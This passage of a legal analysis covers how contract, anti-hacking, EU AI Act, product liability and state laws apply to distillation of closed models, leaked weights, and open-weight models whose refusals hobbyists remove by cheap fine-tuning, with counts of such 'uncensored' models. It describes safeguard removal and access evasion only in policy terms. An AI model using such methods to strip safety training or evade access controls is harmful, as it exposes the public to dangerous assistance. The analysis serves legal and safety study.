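A contract can avoid this problem by fixing the sum in advance. In late 2024, the social media platform X added a charge of $15,000 per million posts for large-scale collection that breaches its terms. Courts enforce such charges if they were reasonable when the parties agreed to them. OpenAI's consumer terms set no charge for training a rival model, and its May 2025 business agreement caps each side's total liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply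 to wilful misconduct, so a customer that knowingly trained a rival would probably lose its protection, though one that honestly believed its tax model did not compete with OpenAI might keep it.

OpenAI also sends most disputes to private arbitration, so the public might never learn of a ruling. It can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". That would help against a customer who is still sending questions, but it is poorly suited to one who has finished training and now only sells the model.

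### People who never agreed

The contract claim fails against someone who gets a stripped model from a third party. Suppose the hobbyist in case 2 alters a Llama model and uploads it, and a student downloads it. Meta makes people accept its licence before they download Llama from its official pages, but the student never visited those pages and so has no contract with Meta. Even if the hobbyist broke the licence by leaving out its text, that does not bind the student. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing.

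Meta does have a contract with the hobbyist, and its policy clearly forbids what they did. But Meta gave the model away, so it would struggle to show that it lost any money. At best it might get a court order making the hobbyist take down the upload, but that would not affect the student's copy.

Answers can end up outside the terms in the same way. If a customer posts a million ChatGPT conversations online, another company can train on them without having promised OpenAI anything. The customer may not have broken a promise either, because AI companies generally let people share answers. Courts sometimes enforce a restriction against later owners of an object or a copy of a program. Henderson and Lemley think this would not work for answers, because the developer attaches no terms to the text and claims no property in it.

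Open-source software has the same problem with third parties and solves it through copyright. A programmer lets everyone copy a program on certain conditions, and anyone who copies it without meeting them infringes copyright, even if they never agreed to the conditions. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). This works only for material protected by copyright, and model weights probably aren't protected in the United States. If they aren't, Google can't use copyright to stop someone from copying Gemma after withdrawing their licence.

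The laboratory in case 1 accepted the terms under false names. It is still bound by them, but the developer has to prove that the laboratory was the one that accepted them. If a reseller opened the accounts, the terms bind the reseller instead, and the developer would have to claim that the laboratory induced the reseller to break them. That is a state tort claim, which federal copyright law may bar.

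### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state laws that create equivalent rights. Contract law is mostly state law, so a promise not to copy something that copyright leaves free could be preempted. The promise could be an ordinary bargain, which courts enforce, or an attempt to create a private copyright, which they should not enforce.

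In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had sold consumers a disc of listings from thousands of telephone directories under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and sold access to the listings online. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because a contract restricts only the people who made it while a copyright restricts everyone. Many courts have followed this decision.

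The appeals court in New York took the opposite view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results, which Genius's terms forbade. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court held that it was really trying to control copying, which only copyright law could let it do. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, so the answer still depends on where the developer sues. Henderson and Lemley consider the facts almost identical to distillation.

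In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the court overrode a website's terms for a different reason. Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold them, and X sued for breach of contract. Judge William Alsup, a trial judge in San Francisco, decided that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, which is the test for conflict preemption. He wrote that X was trying to create its "own private copyright system". X's users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence, so X was claiming a power to exclude others that it did not have. Its terms also made no exception for fair use and covered user names and "likes", which copyright leaves free for anyone to use.

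In November 2024, Alsup let X continue with an amended claim that the scraping had caused server failures and slowed the site, an injury unrelated to who may copy a post. A copier that overloaded an AI developer's servers could face a similar claim, but Anthropic's complaint against the Chinese laboratories is about what they learned.

European law is more favourable to such contract terms. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had collected flight data in breach of Ryanair's terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not limit what an owner can forbid by contract if neither copyright nor the database right protects the data. Ryanair was therefore freer to set its own terms than if its data had been protected. A European court could therefore enforce a ban on training rivals that an American court would override, unless another rule, such as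 competition law, made the ban void.

### How weak the terms are

Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training rivals are the terms least likely to survive in an American court. They argue that all of Judge Alsup's objections to X's terms apply to these bans, because the developer does not own the model's answers, has told its customers that the customers own them, and is trying to take away a fair use defence that it relies on for its own training. The bans could also raise problems under competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it offers a service on condition that the customer does not compete.

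Henderson and Lemley are more hopeful about bans on harmful use. A promise not to write malicious code or impersonate people has more to do with public safety than with copying, so a court has a better reason to enforce it. Meta's ban on removing safety measures probably belongs with these terms. But Henderson and Lemley would still prefer that legislators rather than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

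Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its terms by 2025. They suggest developers have avoided doing so because defeating the preemption argument would also help every website whose terms forbid AI companies to scrape it. These websites include Google's YouTube, which other companies reportedly scrape in breach of its terms.

Their argument is weakest against a large commercial customer. Alsup was worried about standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and he expressly excluded contracts negotiated between sophisticated companies. The posts in his case were also open to anyone, while an answer sent to one paying customer is not. Enforcing that customer's promise leaves everyone else free to use the text if they come across it.

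The objection about competition is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's terms are governed by California law, which generally voids agreements that stop employees from working for a rival. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that a restriction between businesses is void only if it harms competition on balance. OpenAI could argue that the customer was free to train on another model's answers, though that argument gets weaker as more developers adopt the same ban.

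A developer could also charge for permission to train on its model's answers and sue anyone who did so without paying. Even courts that readily override contracts tend to enforce a promise to pay.

Terms also give a company grounds to close an account without going to court or proving any loss. In 2024 OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate. In court, a model developer with good records would have a reasonable chance against the customer in case 4, at least where judges follow *ProCD*, but might not recover much money.

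### Van Buren and hiQ

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a 1986 American law against hacking. It criminalizes obtaining information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Victims can also sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000. For years, many courts held that someone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their access, so a breach of contract could be treated much like hacking.

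The Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in exchange for money. He used his own valid login on his patrol-car computer, as Epstein Becker Green's *U.S. Supreme Court Favors Narrower Reading of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* recounts. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The gate was up for Van Buren because he was allowed to use the database, so his corrupt purpose did not put him in breach of the Act. The customer in case 4 is in the same position, because the developer gave it access and it used what it received for a forbidden purpose.

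The company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that visiting pages open to anyone with a web browser was probably not access without authorisation, even after the owner had objected. The decision gives little protection to people who copy closed models, because developers generally require an account for heavy use.

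In 2022, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping profiles and having contractors use false accounts. The two companies then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. LinkedIn's contract claim was stronger than its claim under the hacking statute, which suggests that website terms are sometimes stronger than Henderson and Lemley fear.

### False accounts and evaded bans

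The laboratory in case 1 lied to get in, and *Van Buren* does not settle whether that counts as hacking. The closest appeal decision is *USA v. Cuomo* (2025), a debt-collection case in which Judge Kearse of the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Guy Cuomo. He helped run a company that found out where debtors worked and sold the information. Its staff started applications for unemployment benefit on state websites in the debtors' names, and New York's site then showed them each debtor's latest employer. The staff disguised the company's internet address after states blocked it, and used a commercial database to answer the personal security questions that states added. The company billed its largest customer more than $1 million for information on 11,294 people.

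Anyone with a name and a working email address could open an account on New York's website, but the state's computer released employment records only after the user proved their identity by entering a valid social security number and the matching address. Cuomo argued that because anyone could open an account, he had entered nothing closed to the public. Kearse held that he had bypassed a gate built into the system when he entered other people's details. She did not have to decide whether written terms alone can count as a gate, a question *Van Buren* left open.

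Sokhansanj thinks prosecutors and developers could use the CFAA in a similar way against laboratories that get back in through false accounts or disguised connections after a developer has cut them off. He agrees that breaking the terms alone is generally not enough to violate the CFAA.

How well *Cuomo* fits case 1 depends on what the developer checked. If it asked only for a name, an email address and a payment card, inventing a name is much like opening an account on New York's website, which was not the gate Cuomo's conviction rested on. If the developer checked identity documents or blocked connections from China, and the laboratory used someone else's identity or hid its location, its conduct looks more like Cuomo's. The laboratory could still argue, as it would against a trade secret claim, that any customer could have got the same answers, whereas Cuomo obtained private records. But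 the CFAA, as worded, applies to unauthorised access whether or not the information is secret.

A ban makes the developer's case stronger. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had collected Facebook users' information with their consent. Facebook told it by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but the company switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough for liability, but that continuing after the letter was access without authorisation. The same court later distinguished *Power Ventures* in *hiQ* because Facebook's pages were behind a password.

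A developer that suspects a laboratory of cloning its model would therefore do well to write to that laboratory by name. If the developer closes one anonymous account among thousands, the user may learn only that this account is closed. After Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, none of them could easily claim to believe it still had permission to use Anthropic's models.

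Courts remain wary of treating rule-breaking as hacking. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), the appeals court in Philadelphia rejected a CFAA claim against two employees who shared passwords against their employer's policy, because nobody had hacked through a technical barrier. Similarly, a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that infringes a security measure, but under its preamble, breaking terms of service should not be the only basis for a prosecution.

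Even a successful CFAA claim might achieve little once the laboratory has finished training. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described the losses that victims can recover as technological harms, such as the cost of repairing damaged files. A developer could probably claim what it spent investigating the false accounts, but not the sales it lost to the rival model. It could also ask for an order keeping the laboratory off its servers, but the statute does not obviously allow an order to delete the rival model, which is stored on the laboratory's own computers.

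The hobbyist in case 2 also works on their own computer. Some scholars have suggested that removing a model's refusals could count as unauthorised access to the part of the model that the refusals blocked. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, because the developer has already given the user the whole file. Someone who downloads the hobbyist's version, or the rival model that the laboratory in case 1 published, has not entered the developer's computers or accepted its terms. Even if the laboratory's staff went to prison for how they got the answers, neither contract law nor the CFAA would stop that person from running the model.

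## Product safety law: who answers for a modified model

Product safety law puts duties on whoever supplies a product, however they obtained the technology inside it. It therefore looks like a promising way to regulate the hobbyist in case 2, who took nothing from anyone. The EU's two main laws of this kind are the AI Act, which regulators enforce, and the Product Liability Directive, which lets injured people sue. In the United States, victims rely mostly on state tort law, and a few states have passed safety laws for developers of the largest models.

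### What a provider owes under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model. By the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much training compute (the number of operations used in training) is typical for a model with one billion weights.

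Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a model to refuse any request, so a provider could meet them all with a model that answers every question about nerve agents.

The Act's safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider may argue that its model is less advanced than the compute suggests. But the Commission will not exempt a model because of its safeguards, which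 is sensible because people can easily remove them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. An order to withdraw an open-weight model, like a takedown order in case 3, would not affect copies already downloaded.

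### The open-source exemptions

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

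To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should qualify. Meta's Llama licence probably does not, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and the guidelines list such limits as disqualifying.

Licence terms that protect safeguards may conflict with these conditions. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on *using* a model where the use would seriously endanger public safety, but they define the right to *modify* a model as freedom to alter it without payment "or other restrictions". A ban on removing refusals, like the one in Google's terms for Gemma 3, restricts modification. The Commission might interpret the allowance for safety terms broadly enough to cover such a ban, but a cautious developer that wanted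 the exemption would have a reason to leave the ban out.

### The one-third threshold

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The Commission considers them one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

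A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the hobbyist's model has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
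- One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Retraining on 10 million tokens to remove refusals: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The hobbyist has used 1/500,000 of the threshold compute and would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Even the 300 million tokens of text about biological threats that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would take only about 1/17,000 of the threshold compute on a model this size. Editing the weights directly, without further training, would use no training compute.

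If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant general threshold. This comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The hobbyist used about 1/8,000 of the lower figure.

The Commission chose compute because it is fairly easy to estimate and because very extensive retraining will probably change what a model can do. It did not want to burden everyone who adapts a model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. This is reasonable for most fine-tuning, since a shop that teaches a model its product names should not have to file documents with EU regulators. But compute is a poor measure of changes to safeguards, because a small amount of training can undo a model's refusals.

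The criterion is only indicative, so the European Commission could still argue that removing refusals from a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous biology significantly changes its systemic risk. The hobbyist could reply that the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither the FAQ nor the document that sets out the criterion is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

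The hobbyist has a second defence, because the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers is probably acting commercially, but someone who alters models in their spare time and uploads them for free probably is not, however much compute they use.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third figure in 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an FAQ under which duties may depend on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. Control matters most when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, since the developer still holds the weights. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute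 thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year.

### What the original provider still owes

If the hobbyist is not a provider, the original developer is still the only provider. The 70-billion-parameter model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so its developer had no safety duties under these rules either, unless the Commission has classified the model as a systemic risk for another reason. Without that classification, nobody has a duty to keep the model's refusals in place.

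The provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The Commission says it holds large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller changes, so its risk assessment should assume that people will remove the model's refusals. Most of the measures it can take against this come before release.

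In case 3, the people running the mirrors did not develop the leaked model or have it developed, so they do not fit the definition of a provider. If the developer already offers the model in the EU and the model has systemic risk, the developer should have protected the weights, and the AI Office expects it to report their theft as a serious incident. If the developer has never offered the model in the EU, the leaked copies may have no provider under the Act.

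### Building a product on a stripped model

A company that builds a chatbot on the hobbyist's version is the provider of an AI *system*, not of the model, and systems have their own rules. Since 2 August 2026, the company has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine. It must also mark the output as AI-made, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on EU enforcement (高, 2026).

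Stricter rules on risk management, accuracy and human oversight will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. These might force a recruitment firm to restore some safeguards, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. National regulators will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

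The Act does not classify a general chatbot as a high-risk system merely because it will explain how to make a poison. The Act also does not require the company to restore the refusals the hobbyist removed, except where a ban applies, such as the new one on apps that create fake nude images of real people.

The company could become responsible for the model itself if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. In that case, the guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider. The company would have to produce documentation for a model it had no part in training.

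### The laboratory's distilled model

The laboratory in case 1 is much easier to classify than the hobbyist. It trained its own model and published it under its own name, so it becomes a provider once it offers the weights for download in the EU as part of its business. If it started from its own weights, the one-third criterion is irrelevant because it has not modified anyone else's model.

Whether the laboratory has safety duties depends largely on how much compute it used, and distillation can keep that figure low. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, including answers the copier later threw away, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating the data adds little to the total. If the teacher uses a trillion weights for each token, producing 16 billion tokens at two operations per weight takes 3.2 × 10²² operations, or about 0.3% of the 10²⁵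 threshold. A student could therefore stay below the threshold and still acquire valuable skills from a teacher far above it.

The Commission can deal with this by looking at what the model can do. A model has systemic risk, whatever its compute, if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate models with an equivalent impact. On paper, it would then have full powers over the laboratory. A provider outside the EU must name a representative there if its model has systemic risk, but a laboratory that lied to open its accounts may not do so, and a fine could be as hard to collect as a court judgment.

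The customer in case 4 may be a modifier after all. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model on the closed model's answers about tax forms, it almost certainly used far less than a third of the compute used to train the open-weight model. It would then have duties only as the provider of its tax chatbot.

### Compensation under the EU directive

Injured people can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. The AI Act does not give them this right. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

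Under the old directive, it was unclear whether software was a product. Under the new one, it is, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. The new directive's preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not count information or "mere source code" as products. A chatbot is clearly covered. A bare file of weights is less clearly covered because it cannot run without other software. But the weights determine what that software does, so a court would probably treat the file as a component rather than as information.

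A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses. Suppose a hacker uses a company's chatbot, built on a model stripped of its safeguards, to break into a woman's computer and wipe her family photographs. She can claim for the lost data even though she never used the chatbot. The hacker's crime does not by itself reduce the company's liability, but she still has to show that the chatbot's failure to refuse caused the loss. The company would reply that the hacker could have used another model or none at all.

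Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that one is likely. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The Directive therefore doesn't cover a business that loses a month's sales to ransomware, or someone who pays too much because of a chatbot's bad tax advice.

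### Substantial modification and free software

Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. Software changes can qualify as substantial modifications, according to DataGuidance. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk.

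This definition suits stripped models much better than the one-third threshold because it is based on risk rather than compute. Removing refusals from a model that can explain how to make dangerous pathogens clearly increases the risk. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so the hobbyist cannot rely on them here.

The condition about foresight is harder to apply. A careful developer will have foreseen that people would remove its model's refusals, and the AI Act expects developers of models with systemic risk to foresee this. The hobbyist could then argue that the modification was not substantial, and would be protected because the developer had been careful. A court could avoid this result by holding that a manufacturer "foresees" only changes it has planned for and made safe, but the wording does not clearly require that.

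The hobbyist probably will not need the argument, because the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption exists to protect innovation and research, according to the preamble in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The hobbyist would lose it by charging for the model, and possibly by asking for users' personal data in return, which IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists as commercial in certain instances.

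A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the software's unpaid author is not. The company in the earlier example therefore has good reason to test the hobbyist's model before building a chatbot on it. A person injured by someone who downloaded the model directly has no such company to sue.

The claimant might turn to the developer of the original model, if that developer released the weights commercially. The developer would say that the model refused dangerous requests when it was released. The claimant could answer that the model was defective because retraining could remove those refusals so easily. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have *discovered* the defect when it supplied the product, but this weakness is well known. The developer's better argument is that the public cannot be entitled to expect refusals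 that survive retraining, because researchers have not found a reliable way to make them.

In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI. Claims that the hobbyist or the developer was negligent therefore depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

### American product liability

American product liability is mostly state law. A manufacturer is typically liable if its product is dangerous in a way that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided, or if the product lacks an adequate warning. Courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, though it suggested that software might be.

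In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida extended product liability to a chatbot app. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

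A missing refusal is hard to place on either side of Conway's line. Selling a model without refusals looks like a design choice. But if a user follows the model's instructions for making a poison, the harm comes from information, much as it did in the mushroom case.

### Machines with the guard removed

American courts have long dealt with people who remove safety features, usually from factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though the manufacturer knew the company had altered its machines in this way. A manufacturer had to sell a safe machine, but it did not have to make the safety features impossible to defeat, including when it could foresee the alteration.

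On that reasoning, a developer that published a model with working refusals would not be liable for the design after the hobbyist removed them. But the same court later recognised two limits. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard because the manufacturer might have deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder, it held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design.

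An open-weight model resembles the forklift in some respects, since developers publish weights largely so that people can modify them, and some licences permit any change. The developer would answer that it meant people to adapt the model to their own work, not to remove its refusals. A warning would achieve little in either case, because the hobbyist would learn nothing new from it and a stranger later injured with the model's help would not see it.

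Other states are stricter with manufacturers than New York is. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court held that a manufacturer could remain liable for an altered machine if the alteration was reasonably foreseeable and the original design had contributed to the injury. A developer would struggle to argue that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable, because altered models regularly appear online.

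The injured person also has to overcome the fact that a criminal caused the harm. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner sued companies that had allegedly made the fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made the fertiliser less explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The court reasoned that the bombers had turned the fertiliser into something else and used it to commit a crime the makers had no reason to expect.

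AI developers have had much more warning than the fertiliser companies. OpenAI ran worst-case tests of gpt-oss, so it could hardly claim that it never considered the danger, though the reassuring results could help its defence.

The hobbyist would probably escape strict product liability in most states, because it applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A victim could still sue for negligence but would have to trace the attack to the hobbyist's version of the model and show that it made a difference.

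Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule expressly covers people who modify a system, but they keep their other defences, including causation. Under another California law, SB 813, a developer can volunteer for an audit that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

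### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

State safety laws could regulate models before they cause injuries, avoiding the difficulties of suing afterward. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

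The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 16 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. A frontier model's compute includes both its original training and later fine-tuning. A version with its safeguards removed may therefore be a frontier model itself. But a "frontier developer" must personally have used, or intended to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, so hobbyists are excluded.

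New York's law once addressed distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's best-known training figure, $5.6 million, would have been just above that threshold. The bill also required large developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that posed such a risk.

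Even this version would have missed many copiers. It defined distillation as training a *smaller* model on a larger one, so the clause didn't cover a model as large as the one it was trained on. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and a laboratory that saved most of that money by copying might never have reached the threshold.

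Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. In March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement largely follows SB 53, including its definition of a frontier developer, and has no clause on distillation. It also drops the original bill's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

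Another California bill, the State Assembly's *SB 1047*, would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The hobbyist's compute was far below all of these thresholds.

| Rule | Compute needed to cover a modifier | Compared with the hobbyist's 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original compute known | More than 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 times as much |
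| EU guidelines, original compute unknown and no systemic risk | More than 3.3 × 10²² | 8,000 times as much |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 million times as much |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | 24 million times as much |

The laboratory in case 1 comes under the California and New York laws only if it itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations, since neither law counts the compute that trained the teacher model. If it does, New York's amended RAISE Act applies to a model that operates even partly in the state. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers above the revenue threshold.

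Both laws list theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer in case 3 would not have to report the leak on that ground unless someone had been hurt. New York's original bill would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

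## Hosting sites and bans on particular kinds of model

The hobbyist in case 2 may be anonymous, but the site hosting the altered model is identifiable and can delete the file. The largest such site, Hugging Face, holds about three million models, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). The law mostly requires a host to act only when it learns that a particular file is unlawful. A model stripped of its safeguards usually isn't unlawful, unless it is one of the few kinds that legislators have banned because of their purpose.

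### How many stripped models there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), contains the most recent count of stripped models. They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label such models, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and remove the irrelevant ones, about 30%. The remaining 12,360 pages, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Most of the rest were blends of several models.

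That is about 0.4% of everything on the site, but the count is rough because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and a keyword search misses models whose names don't indicate that their safeguards were removed. Uploaders produced about 89 original stripped models a month until late 2025, when someone released a program that automates the work. After that, they produced about 338 a month.

Two counts from 2025 gave similar totals. Sokhansanj found 8,608 such models on Hugging Face and tested how they responded to unsafe requests. According to Garcia and colleagues, the models complied with 74.1% of the requests, so removing refusals often leaves some in place. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a small set of known examples, trained a program to recognise similar models, and found 11,598 among more than 700,000.

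Lin and colleagues also give the best-known download figure, an average of 15,461 per model, or about 179 million in total. This greatly overstates the demand for stripped models. The most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with 20 million downloads, which the French developer Mistral released without safety training, so it had no refusals to remove. Ten entries account for at least 43 million downloads. One user's machines may also download the same file many times. There seems to be no reliable download total for stripped models alone.

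Counts of image models are even less certain. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search for words associated with fake sexual images returned more than 29,000 image and video models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site that specialises in image models. One of the words was "realistic", so the total must include many models made for other purposes.

Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. They classified a quarter of these programs as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

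### What a host must do in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user uploaded if it does not know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. The host has no general duty to search its servers, but it must give people an easy way to report content. A report must say where the content is and why it is illegal. If a careful host could tell from the report that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about it and risks liability by leaving the file up.

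The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, in itself or in relation to an activity. A report that the hobbyist's model will explain how to make a nerve agent does not identify a law that the upload broke, and in most cases there isn't one. The host may still delete the model under its own rules, but it must then tell the hobbyist why.

A report about the leaked weights in case 3 is much stronger, because the theft is public knowledge and EU trade secret law applies to people who knowingly pass on stolen secrets. The rival model in case 1 is harder to assess, because the host would have to decide whether the laboratory extracted it from the developer's model and whether that was unlawful. The Act does not expect hosts to carry out such a detailed examination.

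### Section 230 and copyright notices

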